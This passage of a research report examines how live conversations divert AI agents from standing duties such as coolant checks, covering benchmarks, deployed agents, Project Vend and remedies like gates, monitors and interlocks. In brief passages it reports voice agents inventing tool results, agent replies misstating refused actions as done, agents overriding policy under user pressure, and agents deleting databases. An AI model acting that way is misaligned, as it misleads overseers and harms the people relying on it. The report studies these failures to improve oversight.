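When the user added a request, the agents nearly always reported the new result but often left out an earlier one. Part of the drop in complete reports is expected, because the agents had six results to report instead of five. But if they had been as likely to report each result as in the unchanged conversations, about 77% of the reports would have been complete, instead of the observed 59%.

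The new request may therefore have displaced earlier ones. The smaller drop after a withdrawal could easily be due to chance. He and colleagues also noticed in their recordings that, after a change, Grok Voice 3.0 and Gemini 3.8 Live sometimes invented results for tools that were still running.

The recordings also show conversation delaying a duty. Sometimes a tool had finished while the agent was still asking the user to clarify another request, so the result had to wait.

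#### Questions in the middle of a report

In other conversations, the agent was reading out a five-item report when the user asked it to pause or asked a question. Its instructions were to resume unfinished reports after interruptions.

| Voice agent | Resumed after a pause | Resumed after a question | Items omitted after a pause | Items omitted after a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Live 1.0 | 100% | 90% | 0% | 7% |
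| Realtime 1.5 | 80% | 30% | 8% | 61% |
| Realtime 2 | 5% | 0% | 78% | 80% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 95% | 55% | 6% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 90% | 70% | 43% | 66% |
| Average | 74% | 49% | 27% | 51% |

Every agent answered the user's question, but on average they returned to the report only about half the time. This is the clearest evidence from these simulations that a live interaction can lead an agent to neglect an assigned duty. The effect varies greatly between products, and GPT Live 1.0 showed very little of it.

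The difference may come partly from a missing cue, not only from answering the question. When the user comes back after a pause, their return cues the agent to continue, but after answering a question the agent has to remember the report without a cue. A cooling agent that had just answered an engineer would also lack a cue, so this is part of the practical problem even if answering does no harm.

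Some omissions may also have a technical cause. A voice agent can send audio faster than the user hears it, and an interruption discards whatever hasn't played. If the agent treats everything it sent as delivered, it will skip items the user never heard. The resumption rate is also flawed, because an agent that restarts the whole report is scored as failing. But restarts can't explain most of Realtime 1.5's failures after a question, because it left out 61% of the items.

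He and colleagues also had the user ask for progress updates while a single 60-second tool was running. The agents responded in at least 92.5% of cases. The published results do not include how often the agents then reported the tool's result, which would be more useful to someone relying on a background duty. In all of these conversations, the duty was to read out information, and nothing failed if the agent was late.

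### Which lapses each study can detect

In the invented coolant fault, the duty slipped in four ways. The table shows which of them each study can detect.

| Study | The signal never reaches the agent | The signal arrives too late | The agent has the signal but does not act | The agent recognises the duty but puts it second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gaia2* | Not separately | Yes, by comparing scores with and without generation time | Not separately | No |
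| Li and colleagues | No | Yes, by changing when the agent sees a signal or can respond | Partly, from misses when signals can interrupt | No |
| Zeng and colleagues | Yes, when a run ends before the report arrives | No | Yes, from the checklist | Sometimes, from recorded decisions |
| Chen and Chen | No | No | Partly, from tasks in which Jarvis asks nothing | No |
| He and colleagues | No | Partly, from delays in reporting finished results | Yes, from missing results and abandoned reports | No |

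The last lapse is the hardest to detect because we need evidence of what the agent had recognised. Some traces that Zeng and colleagues published record a decision to use, reject or defer a helper's result. A deferral shows that the agent knew about the result and left it for later. A voice agent that answers a question and then falls silent leaves no such evidence. It may have forgotten the report, believed it had finished, or decided the user no longer wanted the rest.

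## Records of deployed AI agents

Researchers who build a simulation decide when the event happens and can record every step the agent takes. The public record of deployed agents is much more limited, consisting mainly of developers' manuals, product pages and demonstrations, plus a few accounts of long-running experiments. The manuals are still useful because they show what an agent may do without approval and whether it also talks to people.

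Wheatley (2026) reports in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* that businesses usually have a person review critical decisions before an agent acts, and that many users dislike this because the agents are always waiting for somebody.

### Cloud operations

Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) both sell agents that investigate faults in customers' cloud systems and answer engineers' questions. Microsoft's is called Azure SRE Agent. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running. According to Microsoft's *Threads in Azure SRE Agent*, every chat, incident and scheduled task has its own thread, with its own context. An engineer's questions therefore don't fill up the context of an investigation.

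Separate threads don't guarantee that the agent can work on both at once. In April 2026, someone asked on Microsoft's community forum whether the agent runs tasks in sequence or in parallel. A long answer can delay work on an incident only if the agent runs them in sequence, just as the cooling agent's answer delayed the coolant check.

Azure SRE Agent doesn't have to remember to look for faults, because automatic checks alert it to them. *Azure Monitor in Azure SRE Agent* (Suri, 2026) describes a demonstration in which Microsoft staff gave an app the wrong password for its data store. An alert rule searched the app's logs every five minutes, and a scanner checked for new alerts every 60 seconds. When the scanner found the alert, it opened a thread, and the agent traced the errors to the password, replaced it and restarted the app without asking anyone.

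This arrangement avoids the main failure in PM-Bench, where agents rarely queried a channel unprompted. It would be too slow for the coolant fault, though, because a problem could last about six minutes before the agent learned of it, and the racks in that example had only two minutes. Suri doesn't give the time of the repair, so we can't tell how quickly the agent acted once it knew. The alert fired seven times over 35 minutes, but each search covered the previous 15 minutes of logs, so some of those alerts may have come after the repair.

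The six repeat alerts joined the first thread silently. Merging keeps repeated alarms from interrupting an investigation, but it could also hide a second fault. Suri's rule matched several kinds of error, so if the data store had begun refusing connections for another reason, that alert would also have joined the password thread without interrupting the agent.

AWS's DevOps Agent does interrupt itself. According to AWS's *Autonomous incident response*, a triage stage uses AI to compare each new incident with active investigations, typically looking back 20 minutes. If the incident seems related to one of them, the system sends that investigation a message about it. Otherwise it schedules a separate investigation. A wrong match would leave the new fault with an agent busy on an old one until somebody separated the two by hand.

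#### Waiting for a person

Microsoft's *Run modes* describes two levels of freedom for an agent. In review mode, an administrator must approve each change to the infrastructure. In autonomous mode, the agent makes the change and reports it afterwards. Microsoft recommends review mode for incidents in live production systems. But new incident plans start in autonomous mode, so a customer who accepts the default gives the agent more freedom than Microsoft advises.

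AWS sets stricter limits on its agent, which could not change customers' resources until August 2026, when Takayama (2026) tested the new feature in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*. An operator has to approve every change, and the agent will not delete resources even with approval. In Takayama's test, the agent repaired a broken network route after he approved the change, but it could not restore a missing firewall rule because AWS did not support that action.

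Requiring approval can prevent a bad repair, but it can also delay a duty. According to AWS's *ApprovalAction*, when AWS's agent requests approval, it pauses until it gets an answer. In Azure SRE Agent, the list of threads initially shows only those the user started, although incidents also have their own page. An administrator absorbed in a chat with the agent, rather than the agent itself, might therefore overlook another thread in which the agent needs a decision about a fault.

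Cost is another reason to check less often. *3 Ways to Get More from Azure SRE Agent* (dchelupati, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, assures new customers that the agent can handle every alert source and polling every 30 seconds, but advises them to start with less because each investigation uses tokens.

On 1 December 2026 AWS announced Greenlight, a service that uses mathematical proofs to check that an agent will stay within its owner's rules. Wheatley describes these rules as limits on what an agent may do. They could stop an agent from deleting a database, but an agent that neglects a failing pump would not break them.

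### Cooling and plant control

Google's first AI system for data-centre cooling, in 2016, only made recommendations. Two years later, the company let its AI control the cooling directly. DeepMind announced the change in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. According to the trade publication Cooling Post, the idea came from operators, who had found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. The local control system verified each action first, and operators could leave AI control at any time. The AI chose settings but held no conversations, so users' questions could not distract it from controlling the cooling.

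Newer products do include conversation, but not necessarily in the agent that controls the equipment. Phaidra, a company that makes AI for data centres, sells a language-model assistant called Prism, which helps technicians find and troubleshoot problems. It separately sells agents that monitor and optimise the plant. Phaidra claims that its agents adjust equipment "autonomously (i.e. no human supervision)". Phaidra's *Maximize resilience and token throughput across your AI factory infrastructure* lists the data-centre companies CoreWeave, Aligned and AirTrunk among the company's customers.

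The invented cooling agent both runs the pumps and answers questions, two jobs that at least one real developer has separated. A long question to Prism should not delay the agents that run the cooling, unless they share limited computing capacity with Prism or one has to wait for the other.

The cooling results that developers publish would not show whether a system ever responded late to a fault, since a plant can save energy all year and still miss a pump failure. The best-known figure is the reduction of up to 40% in cooling energy that Google reported in 2016. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that such savings are not always comparable between sites.

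Some agents in power stations and similar plants only advise. Emerson's *Ovation AI Agents* describes one that watches a plant start up or shut down, detects stalled steps and recommends what to do next. The plant's operators decide whether to follow the recommendation. Running a plant is also a narrower job than running a grid, where control room staff balance supply and demand across a whole network.

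### Project Vend: a shopkeeper that talked all night

One published experiment gave a single agent both background duties and live interactions. In *Project Vend* (2025), which Anthropic ran with the AI safety evaluation company Andon Labs, an agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius had to maintain the stock, set prices and avoid bankruptcy, and it also dealt with customers on the messaging service Slack. It could not pay suppliers itself, so a person had to be involved in every purchase.

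In the second phase, described in December 2025, Anthropic used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. It also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as a manager to whom Claudius had to report through a Slack channel. Staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that the two had chatted all night and drifted from business to "eternal transcendence". In one message, Cash gave the duration as 12 hours 47 minutes.

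This is clear evidence that an open-ended conversation can occupy an agent with standing duties, but it does not yet show attention diversion, because Anthropic does not report that anything was late. The shop may have had no customers at night. A log of a customer's message going unanswered for hours while the two agents congratulated each other, for example, would show diversion. The duration is also uncertain, because it comes from the agent's own message, which also claimed an "infinite pipeline" of sales.

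Both participants in the conversation were AI agents running on the same underlying model, so neither had to leave at the end of the day. Reporting to Cash was also part of Claudius's job. Developers who add a supervising agent to keep another agent on task should allow for the supervisor becoming the distraction. Anthropic eventually stopped the rambling with firmer prompts, but does not report how many such nights occurred before or after the change.

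#### Other failures in the shop

In conversations with customers, Claudius also gave too many discounts and free items, which went against its standing duty to make a profit. It considered the requests and decided poorly, rather than neglecting its prices because it was busy, so more time would not have helped. Anthropic suspects these decisions came from training models to be helpful.

The manager, Cash, did not solve this problem either. Discounts fell by about 80% after Cash arrived, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many.

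In the first phase, Claudius tended to quote low prices and optimistic delivery times as soon as someone asked for a new product. Anthropic improved this by giving it better research tools and telling it to check both figures before replying, which suggests that the cause was poor tools and procedures. In another case, Claudius and Cash were ready to agree to a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price, not knowing that US law bans such contracts, until a member of staff told them.

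In the best-known accidents with business agents, the harm came from something the agent did rather than from a late or missing response. Wheatley mentions agents that leaked customer data or deleted important databases while trying to finish a task. In the same incident, an agent could also have responded late or not at all to something else, but a report that mentions only the deletion wouldn't show it.

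Forgetting is the hardest of these to distinguish from diversion in a deployed agent. Azure SRE Agent summarises long conversations, and Microsoft states that the agent still remembers important facts and decisions. If a summary did omit a standing instruction, an outside observer might be unable to tell whether the agent missed a duty because it lost the instruction or because a conversation diverted it.

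### Official guidance on industrial control

The most relevant official advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote this voluntary guidance with other US agencies and partners in Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operational technology means the computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment. It includes building management systems, so the term covers a data centre's cooling plant.

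CISA and its partners advise that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these systems, because the models may be unreliable and can invent information. They say operators typically use language models for business tasks, such as analysing exported data, and use other kinds of machine learning closer to the equipment. For AI in general, they recommend limiting active control without a human in the loop, both for safety and because an AI system may respond too slowly for equipment with strict timing requirements.

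Several of the other recommendations would limit the damage from a distracted agent:

- Owners should test an AI system's effect on response times before using it on live equipment.
- They should set thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation or to people.
- They should log the AI's inputs and outputs, and record its actions under a separate identity from those of people and other machines.
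- They should know how often the system raises false alarms compared with real ones.

The guidance discusses distraction only as a problem for people. It warns that false alarms from an AI system can distract operators and lead to further mistakes, but it does not cover an AI system that responds late because an operator is talking to it. An owner could follow the advice on response times by testing an otherwise idle agent, and never discover that its coolant checks were late during conversations.

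Human review is also less reliable than the advice might suggest. CISA and its partners acknowledge that people who depend on AI may miss safety information that the AI misses, and that an AI system in active control can let a problem escalate before operators notice. In some of the accidents investigated, supervisors who were present, or were supposed to be, did not step in.

### What a log would need to show

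Claudius ran a shop rather than infrastructure, and the manuals and product pages for cloud and cooling agents describe no serious infrastructure failure caused by attention diversion. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because companies don't write manuals to report failures, and an outage report may omit diversion even when it contributed. If the racks in the coolant example shut down, the obvious cause would be the failed pump. To discover the diversion, an investigator would have to ask why the standby pump started so late, and would need records to answer.

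The table shows what those records would contain for the invented fault.

| Record | Entry in the coolant example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the fault, from a sensor log outside the agent | Second 20 | How late the response was |
| When the low reading entered the agent's context | About second 63 | Whether the agent could have known |
| Start and end of each answer and tool call | Answers at 15–60 and 73–118 | Whether other work occupied the agent |
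| The instructions in its context at the time | The rule about the standby pump | Whether it had lost the duty |
| Its reasoning before each action | At 118–121, it puts the engineer first | Whether it recognised the duty and postponed it |
| When it acted | Second 166 | Whether it met the deadline |

AWS DevOps Agent already records much of what an investigator would need. Its journal contains every reasoning step and action in an investigation, along with the chat messages from the investigation page, and AWS states that the agent can't alter an entry once it is recorded. But engineers can also chat with the agent about other things during an incident. Without a record of those conversations, timestamped by the same clock as the journal, an investigator couldn't see that one of them had caused a delay. A model's written reasoning may also be an incomplete account of why it acted.

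As with accident reports, investigators need data from uneventful days to show that a conversation caused a delay, even when they have a complete log of the incident. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 alarms in a year, 200 of them during conversations. If it responds late to 10 of those 200 and to 8 of the other 800, it is late 5% of the time during conversations and 1% of the time otherwise.

Part of that difference could still have another cause, since engineers probably ask more questions when the plant is already in trouble. A company that runs an AI agent could reduce this problem by comparing alarms of the same type and severity. Unlike most accident investigators, it can collect such data automatically.

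## Trials of remedies

The right remedy depends on the point at which the agent lost the duty, which a log can show. Delivering sensor readings sooner does not help an agent that already has a low reading and ignores it. Researchers have tried delivering signals faster, keeping a separate record of duties, and dividing the work among several agents. Engineers can also remove the most critical responses from the model's control. None of the trials measured how well an agent performed a standing duty while someone was talking to it, so they test only parts of a solution.

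### Getting the signal in

Reminders and waiting tools can prompt an agent to look, but some harnesses delay alerts while the agent is busy. The coding-agent engine in *Sema Code* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) holds text messages and merges them into one prompt, which saves model calls. An alarm sent as ordinary text would therefore arrive late and share a prompt with whatever users had typed in the meantime. In TriggerBench, models missed far more reminders when the cue came in the same message as an unrelated request.

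AsyncLLM, which Yakushev and colleagues published in September 2026, runs parallel streams of one model so that the model can take in new input while it reasons. Each stream writes to its own block of memory and can read the other blocks directly, without waiting for another stream to finish and send a message. In the monitoring version, one stream quickly checks each new piece of a log and passes anything notable to another stream, which reasons about it.

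Yakushev and colleagues tested this on 34 tasks in which an agent reads a running application's logs and must identify a problem, such as a memory leak. The table shows results for the larger of their two models, Qwen3.6-35B. In each pass, the model generates one token for every active stream, so the number of passes roughly measures time.

| Agent | Correct, out of 34 | Share of the log seen before answering | Passes |
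|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the whole log first | 21 | 100% | 8,452 |
| Can answer after any piece | 16 | 59% | 6,641 |
| Skips pieces that look unimportant | 9 | 66% | 3,686 |
| AsyncLLM | 19 | 55% | 3,837 |

The first agent is the most accurate, but it can't raise an alarm until the log ends. Compared with the agent that could answer at any point, AsyncLLM got three more tasks right and needed 42% fewer passes. That three-task difference could easily be chance, and with the smaller model AsyncLLM got one fewer right. The gain in time is clearer, but AsyncLLM may not have saved any computation, because about two streams were active on average. Running two streams also slowed each of them slightly, from 96 tokens a second to about 85.

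The logs themselves distracted Qwen3.6-35B, which at first reasoned at length about unrelated problems, fell behind the incoming data and got fewer than 10% of the tasks right. Yakushev and colleagues fixed this by adding a paragraph to the prompt that told the model to focus only on resource usage and keep its reasoning short. They gave every agent in the table the same paragraph. A cooling agent with a similar instruction would keep up better, but it might ignore a fault that the instruction did not mention.

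Parallel streams also introduce a new risk. Yakushev and colleagues warn that one stream may take a harmful action before a slower stream that monitors it can intervene.

### Letting one model talk while another works

A developer can also give the conversation and the long-running work to different models. Alibaba's *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026), a technical report on a voice model, describes such a design. The foreground model talks with the user and carries out short actions itself. For longer work, it submits a goal, any constraints and the necessary files to a control program, which records the task and confirms acceptance. The conversation can then continue while a background agent does the work. The agent's questions, requests for permission and results stay attached to the task record.

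The control program separates some events that a single loop can easily confuse. An interruption stops the voice but not the task, and cancelling the task requires an explicit command. The program also records finishing a task and telling the user about it as separate entries, so a result isn't lost when the user talks over the announcement. Some of the commercial voice agents that dropped items from their reports may have lacked this last distinction.

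Alibaba tested a prototype on 134 simulated cockpit tasks, 86 of them short or dependent on context and 48 with several steps. The average times come only from tasks that all four arrangements completed, and the multi-step figures cover just six requests.

| Arrangement | Completed, out of 134 | Time, short tasks | Time, multi-step tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice model does everything | 97 | 1.5 s | 67.7 s |
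| Voice model delegates everything | 108 | 4.3 s | 38.7 s |
| Voice model delegates only longer work | 122 | 1.6 s | 43.4 s |
| Text model receives the requests in writing | 121 | 3.1 s | 35.4 s |

When the voice model delegated only the longer work, the prototype completed 25 more tasks than the voice model did alone. But the text model did almost as well without a voice model, so the gain may come largely from giving hard tasks to a model that is better at them. When the voice model delegated everything, the prototype completed 13 fewer tasks than the text model did from written requests, perhaps because the voice model misheard or omitted something when handing work over.

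The prototype used the older version 3.0 as its voice model and delegated tasks in a simpler way than the full design. The test did not measure what happens when a user keeps talking during background work, so it supports dividing tasks by type but does not show that the division protects a duty from conversation. In the full design, the background agent receives work only when the foreground model hands it over, and a conversation could delay that handover. A developer should therefore assign a duty such as a coolant check to the background agent from the start.

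The remedy for distraction in the voice model also made it somewhat harder to interrupt. Version 3.1 replied to irrelevant background speech in 13% of tests, compared with 73% for version 3.0. But when the user did interrupt, version 3.1 went back to what it had been saying in 13% of cases, up from 3.5%.

### Keeping the duty alive

An agent that receives every signal still needs to connect each one with what it is supposed to do. PRO-MEMORY, which Bei and colleagues published in November 2026, stores each intention outside the conversation. The record contains the goal, any condition for acting, whether the task recurs, and links to the observations it came from. At each step, the model reviews up to eight intentions and decides whether to act, wait or look something up, or whether the task is already done or withdrawn. It can act only if an earlier observation provides a reason and the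 current one provides an opportunity. Once the agent has acted on a task, the task leaves the list unless it recurs.

The table compares five models with and without PRO-MEMORY on PM-Bench, the simulated week with 81 tasks. The counts are calculated from the rates Bei and colleagues report.

| Model | Misses without | Misses with | False alarms without | False alarms with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46 | 20 | 18 | 8 |
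| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37 | 26 | 46 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 47 | 30 | 19 | 5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 42 | 23 | 23 | 8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 52 | 33 | 18 | 4 |

Both kinds of error fell in every model, so the system did more than make the agents more or less cautious. The agents still missed between 25% and 41% of the tasks. Bei and colleagues turned off extended reasoning, and newer models might do better.

Remembering the tasks was probably not the main difficulty. When Bei and colleagues made the system discard its list at every new event, F1 fell by only about 2 points in the two Claude models. Replacing the linked observations with the most recent ones lowered Haiku's F1 by 8.5 points and more than doubled its false alarms. The models could apparently find most of their tasks in the conversation without the list, and benefited more from a separate step that checked whether each task was due.

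With Sonnet, the simulated week used 1.61 million tokens, or about 20,000 per step. A cooling agent that made one such decision every 30 seconds would use about 58 million tokens a day. PM-Bench also lets an agent take several actions in one step, so the test could not measure the harm of putting current responses ahead of remembered tasks.

Results were less clear-cut on a second benchmark, ProactiveBench, which tests whether an assistant offers help at the right moments while someone is coding or writing. With GLM-4.7, PRO-MEMORY missed 9% of these moments and the strongest rival system missed 29%. But 44% of PRO-MEMORY's offers were unwanted, compared with 32% of the rival's. Both systems had an F1 of 0.70.

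In *Don't Lose the Thread*, Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026) try a related idea, letting an agent clear its own cluttered context. This helped with web research, but only the original instructions and the agent's saved notes survive each reset, so the agent could lose a duty assigned later.

#### Showing, telling and enforcing

A record of duties is useful only if it changes what the agent does. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) tested agents on projects such as buying equipment, varying how they received the record of finished, blocked and cancelled steps. Over 44 turns, a simulated user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one and mentioned others that were already done. An agent succeeded only if it took every required action exactly once and no others. The table gives success rates for ten-step projects without extended reasoning.

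| What the agent received | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 38% | 25% |
| An accurate checklist with every message | 55% | 32% |
| An instruction for each request, such as "already done" | 84% | 68% |
| The instruction, plus a gate that refused wrong actions | 98% | 98% |

Agents often ignored an accurate checklist. Qwen3-235B did better with an unverified list it wrote itself, scoring 70%. With extended reasoning, the differences shrank, and the model's scores ranged from 80% with only the conversation to 95% with the gate.

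The gate is less useful against attention diversion than these figures suggest, because it can block an action but can't make an agent do a coolant check it has skipped. Zhang, Kweon and Han counted 68 omissions by Qwen3-235B behind the gate. In 17, the agent had an instruction to do the step and still declined. In another 35, the gate's record wrongly marked the step as blocked. A harness could address this limitation by holding the agent's next reply to the engineer until the overdue check has run.

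Even a few errors in the gate's information also lowered success. When another model reworded the user's requests, the system misread about 2.3% of them, or roughly one per project, and success with the gate fell from 100% to 78% on the projects tested both ways. Refusals could also mislead people. After 70 of 86 refused actions, Qwen3.6-35B's reply read as if the work had been done. Telling the agent about a refusal in the same turn solved this.

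On PM-Bench, the ranking changed. The checklist worked best for Qwen3-235B, scoring 0.77 compared with 0.70 to 0.72 with a gate. For Qwen3.6-35B, a gate that enforced a model's judgement of which tasks were due scored 0.55, worse than the 0.63 it scored with no record. This gate was meant to prevent false alarms, but it refused about 22 choices per run, 17 of which were correct and became misses.

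The difference is that the gate can look up whether a step is finished or cancelled, but it has to interpret text to decide whether a scene calls for a task. For example, it can compare flow with a threshold directly, but it has to interpret an engineer's remark that one loop "looks a bit low".

A warning is not enough if a duty must survive a persistent user. In a simulated airline help desk, Zhang, Kweon and Han tested a warning that the agent could override by repeating the action. Qwen3-235B received 30 warnings and overrode 8 of them in violation of the airline's policy, typically because the simulated customer was pressing it. With a gate that always refused, no such violations got through.

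### Giving the duty to its own agent

An engineer can't take up the turns of an agent that only watches the coolant, which is a strong argument for a dedicated monitor. But adding agents can create a different kind of neglect. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found across 12 tasks that teams behaved less ethically than single agents, even though each member had been trained on ethical behaviour. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) then investigated the cause.

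In the main experiment, Claude agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager divided it among eight coders. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. These goals conflicted, because treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, but the budget allowed treatment for only 14.

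Teams tended to favour the budget, and their programs caught a smaller share of cases than those written by single agents. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and only 1 to 5 for two less capable models. Teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice the missed patients or try to fix the problem. Some agents saw the problem and left it to somebody else. These behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, but Srinivasan and colleagues observed them rather than controlling them, so the researchers can't be sure the behaviours caused it.

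The next table shows how much various changes improved on the ordinary team, averaged over five models. The second task was to build a news recommender, scored by the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

| Change | Sepsis cases caught | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat for all agents | +13 points (could be chance) | +4 points |
| Safety document written by the manager | +15 | +5 |
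| One coder named as safety lead | +26 | +2 (could be chance) |
| Safety lead and document | +32 | +9 |
| A single agent instead of a team | +24 | +12 |

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap. Neither did telling every coder they were personally responsible for safety, or requiring them to escalate concerns to the manager.

A dedicated coolant monitor resembles the safety lead in that one agent clearly owns the duty. But the lead also had the authority to change any file. A monitor that can only report to the agent talking with the engineer is closer to the escalation rule that failed, and it still relies on the distracted agent to act. The monitor should therefore be able to start the standby pump itself. Srinivasan and colleagues studied software projects and consulting proposals rather than live monitoring, so their results are better evidence about how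 to set up a dedicated monitor than about whether to have one.

Part of the improvement on the sepsis task may also come from treating more patients, which catches more cases but includes some people who don't have sepsis. Combining a lead with a document made teams slightly more cautious on average than a single agent, which suits a duty where a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

### Taking the response away from the model

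All of these remedies still rely on a model to notice the fault or choose the response. Engineers can remove that dependence for a few critical faults. An interlock is a fixed rule, in wiring or simple code, that forces or blocks an action when a measured condition holds. Automatic escalation passes an unresolved alarm to someone else after a set time. A watchdog timer triggers a response when an expected check or action does not happen. CISA and its partners similarly advise setting thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation or to people.

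The table applies these ideas to the invented coolant fault, in which the pump fails at second 20 and the racks shut down at second 140. It assumes the flow drops immediately.

| Rule | When it acts |
|---|---|
| Start the standby pump after 5 seconds of low flow | Second 25 |
| Start the pump if no flow reading has arrived for 40 seconds | Second 43 |
| Page a technician after 30 seconds of low flow | Second 50 |
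| Start the pump if it is not running 15 seconds after the agent receives a low reading | Second 78 |

The agent started the pump at second 166, so any of the three automatic starts would have saved the racks. They cover different lapses, however. The 40-second timer responds to a late check, but not to an agent that reads the flow on time and ignores it. The 15-second timer covers that case, provided that only a running pump can stop it. If acknowledging the alarm also stopped the timer, the agent might acknowledge it and return to the engineer's question without starting the pump.

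A paged technician would have 90 seconds to respond, less than half the time that nurses with a single patient typically took in the children's hospital study. Paging someone is therefore better suited to slower faults or to backing up an automatic start.

#### False trips

A timer can turn misses into false alarms if it doesn't fit the harness. If the agent has to finish every answer before it can read the flow, a 45-second answer leaves at least 48 seconds between readings. The 40-second timer would then start the standby pump every time the engineer asked a question, and staff would soon be tempted to switch the timer off.

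Setting the timer to 80 seconds would avoid this, because the longest normal gap is 75 seconds, but it might leave only 40 seconds before the racks shut down. A better solution is to let the harness run checks between steps. With 5-second steps, the longest gap is 35 seconds, so the 40-second timer acts only when something is wrong.

#### Unforeseen faults

Fixed rules need to cover only the critical faults and can leave the rest to the agent. They cover only what somebody foresaw, and operators may want a language model because it can deal with the unexpected. But a rule doesn't need to identify the cause of a fault. A rule that responds to low flow works whether a pump has failed, a filter has clogged or somebody has closed the wrong valve.

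This reply is convincing for the coolant, but a fixed response can be wrong when the cause is unforeseen. If a pipe has burst, for example, starting a second pump will spill more coolant. A rule also depends on its sensor, which can be wrong, as the valve reading at Milford Haven was. Engineers can reduce these risks with a leak detector that keeps the second pump from starting, or with a second sensor of a different kind, but each addition can also fail or trip by mistake.

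Some critical duties have no reliable threshold. For example, an AI controller that supervises coding agents may need to notice that one of them is about to delete the wrong database. A fixed rule can block every deletion, but this would also stop legitimate work. It can instead require a person's approval, but this would bring back the delays of waiting for a busy administrator. A timer can confirm that the controller opened the agent's log, but not that it understood it.

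## How to test an agent's priorities under load

No published study seems to have measured how well an AI controller keeps up a standing duty with deadlines while someone is talking to it. The test below would do this by giving the same agent the same faults with and without a conversation. The difference between its two miss rates measures the diversion. The design combines methods from psychology, software operations and existing agent benchmarks, but nobody seems to have run it as a whole.

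### Secondary tasks and the Multi-Attribute Task Battery

Human-factors researchers often measure workload by adding a secondary task. A participant might drive in a simulator and press a button whenever a light comes on. The experimenter tells the participant to put the driving first, so slower responses to the light suggest that the driving has become harder. In a test of the cooling agent, the coolant check takes priority over the conversation. The agent may therefore answer the engineer more slowly under heavy load, but it fails if it misses a fault.

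This method needs a baseline for each task on its own because doing two tasks at once can worsen performance on either one, as in Dai and Fan's counting tests.

*The multi-attribute task battery for human operator workload and strategic behavior research* (Comstock and Arnegard, 1992) presents a set of tasks that resemble a flight crew's work but don't require a trained pilot. The current software is NASA's *Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB-II)*. Participants monitor instruments, keep a drifting target centred, respond to radio messages and use pumps to keep tanks at the right level. The experimenter can automate individual tasks, making it easy to compare one task alone with several at once. The experimenter can also set response time limits and pump flow rates, according to a user's guide, *The Multi-Attribute Task Battery II (MATB-II) Software for Human Performance* (2011).

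Nobody seems to have published a test of a language model on the battery. One obstacle is the drifting target, which needs constant small corrections. An agent that takes several seconds per step would fail at this regardless of its priorities, so an evaluator could automate that task and keep the other three. The radio messages are only short instructions, so the evaluator would also need to add a real conversation to test for attention diversion.

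### A simulated data hall

A simulated cooling plant would be closer to an AI controller's work. *Task-Aware Harness Provisioning for LLM Agents in Mission-Critical Infrastructure Operations* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses simulations of a liquid-cooled data hall and a power grid, with 120 tasks for each. The tasks include reporting a current reading, predicting a future one and choosing an intervention. On the half of the tasks reserved for testing, GPT-5.4 scored 65% in the data hall and 81% on the grid when it had every available tool and source of information.

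The agent received these tasks one at a time, and nobody was talking to it. An evaluator would have to add a conversation and provide the same tools in every run. GPT-5.4 scored highest with only some of the tools in 5 of the 12 types of data-hall task, so an evaluator who changed the tools between runs could mistake their effect for that of the conversation.

The data-hall simulator is proprietary, so most evaluators would have to build their own. A replacement's clock should keep running while the model computes its next action, as in *Gaia2*.

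The evaluator varies three things independently.

| What varies | Lower setting | Higher setting |
|---|---|---|
| Number of background duties | Coolant check and alarm round | The same two, plus six others such as checking humidity and backup batteries |
| Difficulty of the conversation | Questions that the agent can answer from one record | Planning where to put new racks within a power limit |
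| How engaging the conversation is | A neutral engineer | An engineer who is upset and keeps pressing for an answer |

This gives eight combinations. Two baselines have duties but no conversation, one for each number of duties. Another four have a conversation but no duties, one for each kind of conversation. The test therefore has 14 conditions, 10 of which include faults.

The upset engineer's messages should be as long as the neutral engineer's and ask for the same work. The agent may still write longer answers to someone who is upset, which would delay the next check. The engaging conversation would have caused that delay, but the remedy would be to limit answer length rather than change how the agent ranks its duties. The evaluator should therefore record how long each answer takes.

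### Faults and harmless events

Software engineers test how well a system copes with failures by deliberately breaking part of it, a method called fault injection. *AIOpsLab* (2025) uses it to test AI agents that operate cloud systems, and measures how long they take to detect and repair a fault. It also includes problems with no fault, and some agents wrongly reported one.

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with 90 cloud-operations problems, recommends injecting the causes of faults rather than their symptoms. If a tool simply discards network traffic, for example, the agent can fix the problem only by stopping the tool. An evaluator of the cooling agent should therefore stop the simulated pump instead of faking a low flow reading, so that starting the standby pump restores the flow.

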